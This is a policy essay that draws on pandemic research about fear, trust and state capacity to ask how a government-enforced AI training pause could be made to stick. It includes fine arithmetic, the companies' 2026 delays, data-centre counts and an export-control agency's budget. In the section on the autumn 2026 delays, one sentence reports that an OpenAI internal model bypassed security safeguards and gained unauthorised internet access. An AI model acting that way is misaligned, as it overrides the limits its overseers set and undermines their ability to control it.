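The two designs have different weaknesses and reach similar answers, which is good but not conclusive evidence that fear caused most of the change in behaviour in the first weeks. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. Death rates were important in some of their models, but strict lockdowns mattered more in those that followed countries over time. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite a study by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policy, though it could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did.

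Both studies also measure shopping, so they provide little evidence about private gatherings or workplaces without customers. A law with a small average effect can still have a large effect on the businesses it names. American restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30%, while visits to food shops rose by 27%.

An AI pause would also target particular businesses, so by analogy it could sharply reduce the banned training even if general appeals for caution achieved little. Companies would probably move their chips and researchers to work that was still legal, as diners switched to grocery shops. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because anyone walking past can see that a restaurant is open, while a training run is harder to detect.

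### A condition for obedience

In an article published by his business school, Chicago Booth, Syverson explains that fear alone leaves people less careful than they should be, because they weigh the inconvenience of precautions against the benefit to themselves and don't fully count the risk of infecting others. He therefore sees a sound argument for restrictions even though most of the fall in visits was voluntary.

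His reasoning extends to a simple condition. A person or firm obeys a rule when

C ≤ R + N + (p × F)

C is the cost of obeying, including any profit given up. R is the private risk that obeying avoids, N is the pull of social norms, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. For a 75-year-old Dane in March 2020, R was probably larger than C, so they needed little legal pressure to obey. R was small for a healthy 20-year-old, whose compliance depended mainly on norms and penalties.

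Now take an AI developer that is considering a forbidden training run. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the run is worth $10 billion, the chance of detection is 50%, and both private risk and social norms count for almost nothing. The condition becomes

$10 billion ≤ 0.5 × F

The penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter the developer, because at that amount cheating breaks even on average. Existing AI laws would impose far less. With a 90% chance of detection, about $11 billion would be enough, but with a 10% chance the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion. No fine can take more than a company owns, so beyond some point only better detection or other penalties, such as prison for executives, can deter cheating.

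The required fine is lower if the authorities can also take away what the developer gained. Suppose inspectors who discover the run destroy the model before it has earned anything. The developer then keeps its $10 billion only if it escapes detection, and at a 50% chance of detection a fine of just over $10 billion is enough to deter it. This works only if inspectors find every copy, and they can't take back what the company's researchers have learned from the model.

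In practice, the result depends on what the developer believes. A company that overestimates its ability to hide a run will underestimate the chance of being caught, and no one outside the company can observe its estimate. The value of the run is also uncertain.

### Whether developers' fear could replace penalties

The example sets private risk near zero, but some AI company leaders say that their technology could destroy humanity. If they believe it, R could be very large. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion thinks skipping the run would lower its own chance of ruin by two percentage points. Avoiding that risk is worth $10 billion to the company (0.02 × $500 billion), so it would obey without any penalty.

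But even two points may be optimistic for one company acting alone, because it would still be exposed to the models its rivals build, as would a country that paused alone.

Fear can even give a developer a reason to keep building. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If the company stopped alone, its estimate of the risk of a bad outcome would double, from 20% to 40%. R is then negative, and the more the company distrusts its rivals, the larger the penalty needed to stop it. A ban that reliably stopped its rivals too would remove this motive, so a developer's fear supports a pause only if the developer expects the others to obey.

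Anthropic has used a version of this argument to justify weakening its own rules. It had pledged to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the revised policy, Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem" and argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow, but raised the concern that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

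### The delays of autumn 2026

Later that year both leading American companies voluntarily slowed down. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as reported in Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

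Anthropic's delay is the clearer case of caution, because Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted it. On 30 November he disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects. Yicai reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it hasn't met its standards by January.

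Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, reports that its model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. In the same modelling, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would have a larger effect. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

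Both claims can be true, because a company can lose a large part of its lead in a six-week delay that makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate comes from a model of events that have not happened, so the exact number of days is very uncertain, but the delay would have to be many times longer than estimated to amount to a pause.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third thought an employee would expose such a public deception. It was similarly hard to tell how much residents gave up under county stay-at-home orders, because some were already at home.

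Reputation may explain part of the delay. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread through a "Race to the Top". Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. This adds to N in the condition above. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to race.

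Fear may also be an unreliable motive over a long pause. Seyd's *Coronavirus restrictions* describes his and Feifei Bu's analysis of surveys from Austria, Britain and Germany between April 2020 and February 2021. In Austria, the link between fear of the virus and compliance grew stronger until June 2020 and then weakened until December. Britain and Germany showed broadly the same pattern. Developers might similarly get used to the danger if a pause passed without incident, but their fear could also grow if AI kept improving despite the restrictions.

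### Could company leaders simply agree to stop?

If each company continues because the others do, the leaders could try to stop together. Grace argued in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026) that this should be easier than people assume. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and all four are rich, powerful and well connected. She asks whether, if they agreed that they wanted a mutual pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they need and work out how to verify it. She asks the same about winning over China's leader, who presumably has interests they could appeal to.

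Grace is proposing that all the companies stop at once, so none would fall behind. The usual reply, that rivals gain when one firm stops, explains why no company wants to stop first, but it is a stronger reason to doubt that companies would keep such an agreement. Once the others have stopped, each company can gain by training in secret, and the only penalty for breaking a voluntary agreement is a loss of reputation. A company outside the agreement could also catch up. Trust among the four leaders would help with secret training, but whether an outsider catches up depends on people who may not share the leaders' fears.

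Events since April give Grace some support. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. By early December, however, the companies had announced only separate delays.

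The leaders may also be less willing to accept a mutual pause than Grace assumes. Amodei rejects a pause and wants AI development only to slow down.

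## Trust in government, in other people and between states

Fear was least effective at keeping people home when they expected to survive an infection, so governments needed another way to get them to cooperate. Seyd found that trust had more influence on compliance among people who were less afraid of the virus. Trust may matter to an AI pause for the same reason, since many people who would have to obey or vote for one don't feel threatened by the next training run.

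The pandemic produced a good deal of evidence about trust in government and in other people, but much less about trust between rival states.

### How trust can replace enforcement

In *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key*, Besley and Dann (2023) argue that citizens comply when they believe the government has their interests at heart, and that relying on consent usually takes a state fewer resources than imposing penalties. A trusted government needs fewer police to carry out a given policy, and it can attempt policies that it could not enforce on an unwilling population.

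Besley and Dray (2022), in *Trust as state capacity*, turn this idea into a model. The government knows whether a policy is worthwhile, but citizens see only that it has introduced the policy. A trustworthy government introduces only worthwhile policies, while an untrustworthy one sometimes acts for private gain. The more citizens trust the government, the more its decision persuades them that the policy is needed. They also want to do the right thing, so this belief gives them a reason to obey. The share who do so is

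share who obey = (B + K) ÷ M

B is the benefit citizens expect from the policy, K is the expected penalty for disobeying, and M is the cost of obeying for the person who finds it hardest. The model spreads everyone else's costs evenly between zero and M.

Suppose that a worthwhile policy brings a benefit of 10, a needless one does harm of 10, M is 12 and there is no penalty. Citizens initially think that the policy is as likely to be needless as worthwhile, and that an untrustworthy government decides correctly 60% of the time. If they think there is a 20% chance that their government is trustworthy, its announcement raises their confidence that the policy is worthwhile to 68%. B is then 3.6, and 30% of them obey. If they think the chance is 80%, their confidence rises to 92%, B is 8.4, and 70% obey. To make everyone obey, the distrusted government would need an expected penalty of 8.4, and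 the trusted one would need 3.6.

Low trust can also prevent a good policy from being tried, because even a well-meaning government may drop a measure if it expects few people to comply. In this model, the best level of enforcement is either none or enough to make everybody obey, since moderate penalties hurt the many people who still disobey.

Governments' choices in the pandemic roughly fit the model. Besley and Dray compared European countries and the United States and found that governments used more voluntary measures where people had more trust in state institutions. Denmark and Sweden were high on both, while Italy and much of eastern Europe were low on both. Besley and Dray call this comparison illustrative at best, because high-trust countries differ from low-trust ones in many other ways.

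### Trust and obedience in the first lockdowns

*Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) compares how people behaved in 233 regions of 19 European countries between 1 March and 5 April 2020. It uses Google's phone-location records, chiefly of visits to shops and leisure venues. It measures trust by the share of a region's residents who trusted politicians more than the national average in a 2016 survey. Because the survey came before the virus, the answers could not reflect how governments handled it.

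Mobility changed in much the same way in high-trust and low-trust regions until about 15 March, the average date of lockdown, and then fell further where trust was high. In regions where the share of trusting residents was about ten percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, mobility was 1.8% to 2.6% lower. The gap widened as national rules became stricter. There was no such gap in trips to grocers and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed. This suggests that trusting people were following the rules rather than just being more cautious.

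The effect is small, amounting to less than 1% of pre-pandemic visits at a time when several countries had lost well over half of them. It may also be partly due to differences in jobs rather than trust. Bargain and Aminjonov controlled for unemployment and population density, but trusting regions may have had more office workers who could work from home. That would have made little difference in February but a large one in late March, when the gap opened.

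Surveys of individuals also find modest effects. Besley and Dray used long-running British studies that questioned people in May 2020 and again in early 2021. About half reported complying fully with COVID-19 guidelines. Those who rated their trust in government at 5 or more out of 10 were 3.5 percentage points more likely to report full compliance and 6.5 points more likely to have downloaded the official contact-tracing app. Among the same people followed over time, a rise in trust past that threshold was associated with a 3.6-point rise in the chance of reporting full social distancing. Stable traits such as personality can't explain this result. But the change in behaviour may have come first, because someone who has started breaking the rules has a reason to think less of the government that set them.

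Trust may matter more for how long people keep complying. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 23,733 people in 23 countries in April and May 2020 and followed 7,785 of them until September. People who trusted their government more reported more handwashing, avoidance of crowds and self-quarantine, and they gave up these habits more slowly. But these habits were not clearly more common in countries with higher average trust. Trust can therefore help predict which people in a country will comply without explaining why one country complied more than another.

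Britain doesn't fit neatly with the theory that trust leads to compliance. Many Britons distrusted their politicians before the pandemic, but most stayed at home when the first lockdown began. In *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, Woelfert and Kunst (2020) surveyed 301 people in Britain during the first wave and found that neither political trust nor trust in other people was, by itself, associated with social distancing. The sample is small, but the result fits Seyd's finding, since people were probably afraid enough in those weeks for trust to matter less. Confidence in the government also rose temporarily that spring, as it often does in a national crisis.

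### When distrustful people were more careful

*Does High Public Trust Amplify Compliance with Stringent COVID-19 Government Health Guidelines?* (Pak, McBryde and Adegboye, 2021) uses answers from 102,627 people in 58 countries, collected between 20 March and 7 April 2020. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how closely they had followed five precautions, including staying at home, avoiding gatherings and keeping their distance. On average, trust in government made no statistically significant difference to these ratings.

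The average combined two opposite effects. People who trusted their government complied more than those who did not where the Stringency Index was 75 or higher, but distrustful people took more precautions where it was 40 or lower. Each extra point on the index went with 0.22 points more compliance among trusting people and 0.12 points more among distrustful people.

Pak and colleagues suggest that distrustful people were protecting themselves because they thought the government was doing too little. Trusting people may have taken mild rules as a sign that the danger was mild. Bargain and Aminjonov looked for the same reversal in their regions and found no evidence of it, so it may have occurred only in what people reported, not in what they did. The reversal appeared in democracies, but in autocracies trusting people reported more compliance at every level of strictness.

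If the reversal is real, trust makes people follow the government's lead whether it urges caution or plays down the risk. This would be a problem for AI policy if a trusted government told the public that the technology was under control.

### Trust in other people

In a lockdown, each person makes a sacrifice that achieves little unless others make it too. Someone who expects the neighbours to break the rules has less reason to stay home, even if the government is honest.

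Sarracino, Greyling and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Predicts Compliance with COVID-19 Containment Policies*, tried to separate trust in government from trust in other people in ten countries from March 2020 to January 2021. They defined each month's compliance as the strength of the link between the Stringency Index and time spent at home. In the seven European countries, compliance fell until August 2020 and then recovered. In Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, it declined through the year and turned negative, meaning people no longer spent more time at home when the rules tightened.

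The study measured trust using software that scored the words in each country's tweets for the emotion of trust. A separate score for trust in institutions covered only tweets with words such as "government" or "minister". When trust in others rose, compliance tended to rise the following month. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with about 22 more minutes at home per day. Trust in institutions had no reliable effect.

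The 22 minutes is a rough figure. It depends on the assumption that people normally spend 12 hours a day at home, and on an effect that Sarracino and colleagues chose from the middle of their estimates, the largest of which was more than ten times the smallest. Their measure of compliance also rises when people stay home for other reasons, as it did over Christmas in late December 2020.

*Public Trust, Policing, and the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports the opposite pattern from a phone survey in Uganda, where compliance was strongly correlated with trust in government and only weakly with trust in other citizens. Both results could be right in their own settings, since Uganda had an authoritarian political system and Twitter users are an unusual group in any country. It may also matter whether people trust institutions or the people who lead them. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders,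 Determines Compliance* makes that argument in its title, and its researchers had expected trust in expert-run public health bodies to predict compliance better than trust in national politicians.

### Why infection rates are poor evidence of obedience

The most widely quoted figures on trust come from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022). It estimated infections in 177 countries up to the end of September 2021 and adjusted them for season, altitude, income, population density and probable earlier exposure to related viruses. It then tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time.

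Countries with more trust in government and in other people had fewer infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict infections. If these associations are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval: 5.7% to 17.8%), and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%).

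Both estimates assume that the relationship is causal, but Bollyky and colleagues say that they did not design the study to identify causes. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and testing one factor at a time can't separate their effects. The infection figures are also modelled estimates, ranging from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

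A country can also have few infections for reasons unrelated to obedience, such as closed borders or good ventilation. Bollyky and colleagues looked for behaviour that might connect trust with infections. Among richer countries, those with more trust in government or in other people had vaccinated more people. But the only association they report for reductions in movement is with low corruption. Their study is therefore better evidence that trusting populations accept vaccines than that they obey orders to stay at home.

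The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, re-examined the results with other data on 152 of the countries. Trust between people was again associated with fewer infections, but the initial tests found no such association for trust in government. The analysis gave a larger role to state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

Trust between people is more strongly linked to infections than trust in government is. In the best data, trust in government has a modest link with obedience. Neither result suggests that a government could rely on trust alone to enforce a burdensome rule.

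### How governments lost trust

In the United States, compliance soon divided along party lines. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott et al., 2020) used phone-location data and found less social distancing in areas with more Republicans, even after controlling for local policies, population density, cases and deaths. A Republican president was playing down the danger at the time, so some Americans who distrusted him were more careful than those who trusted him. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review, describes an American study in which trust in other people could be associated with lower compliance if the local community opposed the restrictions.

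The division outlasted the lockdowns. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in late 2023, while Democrats' confidence fell much less.

In Britain, officials damaged trust by breaking their own rules. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, drove about 260 miles from London to Durham during the first lockdown, when his wife had symptoms of COVID-19. Newspapers reported the journey on 22 May 2020. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used a survey of tens of thousands of people that had begun before the story broke. Confidence in the government fell sharply in England in the days after the reports, but there was no comparable fall in Scotland and Wales, where respondents rated their own devolved governments.

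That comparison makes it likely that the scandal caused the drop in confidence. Its effect on behaviour is harder to establish, because England was relaxing its lockdown in the same weeks and people could legally go out for more reasons. Britons later learned that staff had held parties in Downing Street while such gatherings were illegal. Besley and Dann cite that affair as an example of how hard it is for a government to restore trust after breaking it.

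In Han and colleagues' survey, people trusted their government most when they thought it was well organised, felt that society treated them fairly and had received clear messages about the virus. How much they thought they knew about the disease made little difference.

### Would people comply again?

Official inquiries have since warned that governments can't assume the same cooperation next time. Australia's review panel reported in October 2024 that trust had eroded and that people were unlikely to accept many of the measures again. New Zealand's royal commission concluded the same year that vaccine requirements had been reasonable in some cases, but that their breadth and duration had harmed people and weakened trust. Britain's inquiry found in November 2025 that politicians and advisers who appeared to break the rules had undermined public confidence.

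These are informed judgements, not measurements of what people would do. Most people who say they would refuse another lockdown are imagining one without hospitals filling up around them, and fear might change their minds as it did in 2020. The Australian and New Zealand findings are still notable because both countries kept deaths low for a long time, so they suggest that a restriction can achieve its purpose and still leave people less willing to accept the next one.

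### Whose trust would a pause need?

An AI pause would put very few citizens under orders, and trust is likely to influence AI companies less than it influenced households.

Besley and Dray's mechanism works because the government knows more than the people who must obey. Frontier companies generally know more about their own models than officials do, so they would learn little about the danger from a ban. In the model's terms, the government's decision would hardly change B, and obedience would depend mainly on K, the expected penalty. Trust in others has a closer parallel among companies, because a company has more reason to stop if it expects its rivals to stop. But a government can inspect a handful of rivals and show each company the results, which it could not do for millions of neighbours.

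Employees are a partial exception. An engineer who learns of a secret training run will be more willing to report it if she trusts the authorities to protect her and to act on the report. This is an inference from how trust works elsewhere, since the pandemic studies did not examine whistleblowers. It suggests that a government should care whether researchers trust the agency in charge, even if their employers would comply only under threat.

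The wider public's trust would mainly affect whether a government adopts a pause and whether the pause survives the next election. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This is weaker evidence of support for a pause than it looks, because the question did not mention a halt and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Support for lockdowns was also high before people had lived through months of them.

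Voters would have to take much of the case for a pause on trust. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* cites a 2024 finding that only four in ten people in OECD countries trust their national government, and equally few believe it uses the best available evidence. In Besley and Dray's account, citizens revise their trust when they later learn whether a policy was justified, but for many pandemic measures they will probably never find out. The problem would be worse for an AI pause, because if it prevented a disaster, its opponents could say there had never been any danger.

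Opponents could also compare a pause with the lockdowns, which might persuade people who think governments overreacted to COVID-19. The comparison would be unfair in an important way, because a pause would not confine people to their homes or close their children's schools. Supporters could weaken it further by avoiding the mistakes made during the pandemic. If one American party imposed a pause over the other's objections, the public could divide along party lines, as it did in 2020. A government that stopped private companies while secretly training its own models would be breaking its own rules, as Cummings did, but with far more at stake.

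Distrust might help a pause in one respect. In Pak and colleagues' survey, distrustful people were more careful when the rules were lax, apparently because they doubted the authorities were protecting them. Voters who doubt that AI companies can control their products may likewise demand stricter rules. But they would also need some confidence in the government enforcing them, and many people distrust both AI companies and the government.

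### Trust between rival states

None of this research measures whether one government will believe another. Danes who trust their government can rely on elections, courts and newspapers to expose its failures, and on years of experience with its officials. The American and Chinese governments have much less of this to rely on when judging each other, and no higher authority can fine either for cheating.

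A promise alone would do little to convince either government that the other had paused, because either could pull ahead by training models in secret. Instead of relying on trust, they would need checks such as the joint inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Even checks require a little trust, because each government would have to let foreign inspectors near valuable chips and code, and believe they were there to count computing operations rather than steal secrets.

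## State capacity and the number of actors to be policed

A government needs state capacity to pay inspectors, tell them where to look and act on what they find. How much capacity an AI pause would require depends on how many companies and buildings the government has to watch, and on how easily the companies could hide a breach.

### Why capable states did not always do better

Researchers can't observe state capacity directly, so many use the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which combines ratings by experts, businesses and households of public services, the civil service and policymaking. Others look at what a state achieves, such as how much tax it collects as a share of GDP, or at its resources for one task, such as hospital beds.

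Cross-national studies find an unreliable link between state capacity and pandemic outcomes. Li-Lin Liang and colleagues compared 169 countries in *Scientific Reports* in 2020 and found lower COVID-19 death rates in those with more effective governments, more testing and more hospital beds. But the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on preparedness, ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both did worse in the pandemic than most other rich countries. Bollyky and colleagues also found that preparedness scores did not predict infections.

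The political scientist Francis Fukuyama predicted in March 2020 that how well countries handled the pandemic would depend on "the state's capacity and, above all, trust in government". Farzanegan and Hofmann (2021), in *A Matter of Trust?*, tested the claim about trust in 72 countries, controlling for factors including wealth, age and hospital beds. Countries with more confidence in government had fewer confirmed cases and deaths in 2020. Public information campaigns were associated with fewer cases and deaths only where trust was high, so a state's ability to inform people may achieve little if they don't believe what it tells them.

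Of two countries in the study, the World Bank rates Slovenia's government as much more effective than Vietnam's, but in 2020 Slovenia recorded 60,482 cases per million people and Vietnam recorded 15. Differences in testing may explain some of the gap. But Vietnam also traced contacts intensively and sent six billion text messages about precautions by mid-April, and a general index of government effectiveness doesn't measure that kind of ability.

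Poor data probably hide part of the benefit of state capacity. A government that can't test the sick or register deaths will report a mild epidemic, which makes capable countries look worse by comparison. Studies can reduce this problem by measuring excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Capable states also tend to have older populations, whom the virus was far more likely to kill.

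Even perfect data might show only a small effect of state capacity. Cronert found that effective governments closed schools later, and the delay lost them some of their advantage. Fear also kept many people at home, whether or not the state could have forced them to stay there.

A high score for general effectiveness is therefore weak evidence that the American or Chinese government could enforce an AI pause. Asking what enforcement would involve is more useful, because the pandemic required states both to police whole populations and to guard a few entry points, which are very different jobs.

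### Fines in New South Wales

Police in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, issued 62,138 fines for breaches of COVID-19 rules. In August 2021 soldiers joined them in parts of Sydney to check that people were staying at home.

The state later withdrew 91% of the fines, in two rounds. Redfern Legal Centre, a community legal service, brought a test case for people who had received fines of A$1,000 and A$3,000. In November 2022 the state conceded that their penalty notices had not described the offence properly, and it withdrew 33,121 fines. Two years later it withdrew another 23,539 and put the refunds for people who had already paid at about A$5.5 million.

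The fines may still have deterred people in 2021, when few suspected that they were invalid. But they show how errors multiply when thousands of officers enforce new and changing rules against millions of people. Officials enforcing an AI pause would issue very few penalties, so they could prepare each one carefully. They would need to, because a company facing a billion-dollar fine would immediately have its lawyers look for such an error.

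### Closing the border in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand also had a strict lockdown, but its longer-term strategy relied on controlling a few airports. From 16 March 2020 nearly all arriving travellers had to isolate themselves for 14 days, but officials could not easily check that they did. Three days later the government closed the border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. From 10 April it sent arrivals straight to guarded hotels for 14 days, and staff later began testing them around the third and twelfth days. About 230,000 people passed through some thirty hotels in two years.

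Australia closed its border to most foreigners on 20 March 2020 and began compulsory hotel quarantine about a week later. It also barred its citizens from leaving without an exemption and later capped arrivals because the hotels had too few places.

Leah Grout and colleagues, writing in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, counted 22 quarantine failures in Australia and 10 in New Zealand up to 15 June 2021. That was about 5 failures per 100,000 travellers in quarantine, or 6 per 1,000 infected travellers. These failures led to eight lockdowns.

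Some infections escaped quarantine through hotel workers. In Melbourne, private security guards caught the virus at two hotels in May and June 2020. A public inquiry linked the resulting outbreaks to 768 deaths and about 18,000 infections, but could not establish who had decided to use private guards. Sydney's June 2021 outbreak began outside the hotels, with a driver who had carried international airline crew.

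New Zealand's last big failure to contain the virus began with a traveller who arrived from Sydney in August 2021 and stayed in an Auckland quarantine hotel. The government locked down the whole country after finding a single case on 17 August, but the more contagious Delta variant had already spread too far to eliminate.

Australia and New Zealand relaxed their border rules once most adults were vaccinated and the virus was spreading at home, because quarantine then prevented much less. New South Wales and Victoria stopped requiring hotel quarantine for vaccinated arrivals in November 2021, and Australia admitted vaccinated tourists in February 2022. New Zealand began letting vaccinated citizens skip hotel quarantine that February and reopened fully on 31 July. Its High Court had ruled in April that quarantine was justified, but that the government's rationing of places in late 2021 had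 wrongly kept some citizens from coming home.

Being islands helped both countries, though Britain is also an island and kept its border largely open in 2020. The two cases suggest that a competent state can control a few entry points for well over a year, but not perfectly.

The number of leaks that a pause could tolerate depends on what escapes. As an illustration, if inspectors lost track of AI chips at the rate at which quarantine failed, one in 20,000, then 300 out of six million chips would go missing. That is enough for about 19 groups of 16, the size above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring, but far fewer than the 12,000 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. A stolen copy of a model's weights is closer to an infection than a missing chip is, because anyone who has the copy can make more.

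### How many companies and data centres?

The counts below cover the companies and sites that regulators would have to police under an AI pause. Most come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the developers, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the chip designers and their suppliers. The entry on chip-making machines comes from MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy.

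| Who or what | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American frontier developers | 5 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Leading American designers of AI chips | 4 | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
| Main manufacturer of their processors | 1 | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Makers of the high-bandwidth memory they need | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, used to print the most advanced chips | 1 | ASML, in the Netherlands |
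| AI data centres in Epoch AI's database, November 2026 | 99 | The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis |

In this chain, packaging plants are a better place to count AI chips than processor factories. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. Packaging is the step that joins processors to memory, and TSMC does it for these chips. The same four companies took only about 12% of advanced processor production, because phones and personal computers use such processors too. An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore see mostly AI chips, while one at a processor factory would see mostly parts for other products.

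The list of developers leaves out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which any international pause would have to cover. It also leaves out much of the hardware, since Epoch AI thinks frontier developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power. A rule for hardware owners would cover more of it, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of that computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the companies that rent it to them could in principle cut off their access.

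Very large data centres are also easier to list than smaller ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites in its database held 44% of global AI computing power in September. But a cluster just above the draft treaty's limit is small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

Even with few sites to police, each one could be difficult, because a large data centre can do a lot of training between inspections. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, the whole site would reach their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7% of that capacity, would take less than three hours. Real runs would take longer, because no developer can use that many chips so efficiently on one model. But an inspector who visited once a month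 could still easily miss a violation, so the largest sites would need continuous monitoring.

### The argument that no one could enforce a moratorium

An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In reply, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that a government moratorium would be hard to enforce because the US government had neither the staff nor the technology to check compliance. It would probably have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and it had no easy way to list them all. A violation would be almost impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. The paper added that the data and computing power behind AI are "readily accessible" and have endless lawful uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard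 to obtain and have few uses.

The main reply is that the supply of chips is concentrated. Scher and colleagues think governments could track new chips from the factory and find existing ones by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from insiders.

The reply makes a convincing case that a government could list the main sites. Epoch AI found its 99 data centres largely from satellite images and permits, even though it had no power to demand records. The Brookings argument also treats the necessary computing power as readily accessible, which is no longer true, at least for training frontier models.

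A pause is harder to enforce because data centres also have lawful uses. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues want to reveal this by putting tamper-resistant devices on the chips, but governments would still have to develop them. Until then, the plan depends on inspectors with continuing physical access.

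Experts also disagree about how much preparation enforcement needs. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require American companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation", using outside auditors with wide access inside each company. IFP, an American think tank, thinks more is needed and recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as well as research programmes on verification and a new, fully verifiable data centre.

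These positions are closer than they look. An auditor who can read a company's internal records may be able to enforce a simple domestic halt, especially if employees can report cheating. But the Chinese government would not trust an American auditor's report that American companies had stopped, so an international pause would need the technology that IFP wants to develop.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

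The American agency with the most relevant experience is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, including those on AI chips. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) reports that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 financial year, with 25 officials stationed abroad. He said it should be "orders of magnitude larger".

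The unit's staff and budget are small for the task. If it abandoned all its other work, it could assign three people to each of the 99 data centres in Epoch AI's database. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, an average of more than the unit's annual budget every day.

The agency has grown, but slowly for most of its recent history. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and it had no long-term workforce plan, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the whole agency's budget at $235 million for 2026 and its request at $450 million for 2027. The request would raise the enforcement unit to 669 positions and put 65 officials abroad, but Congress decides how much of it to grant.

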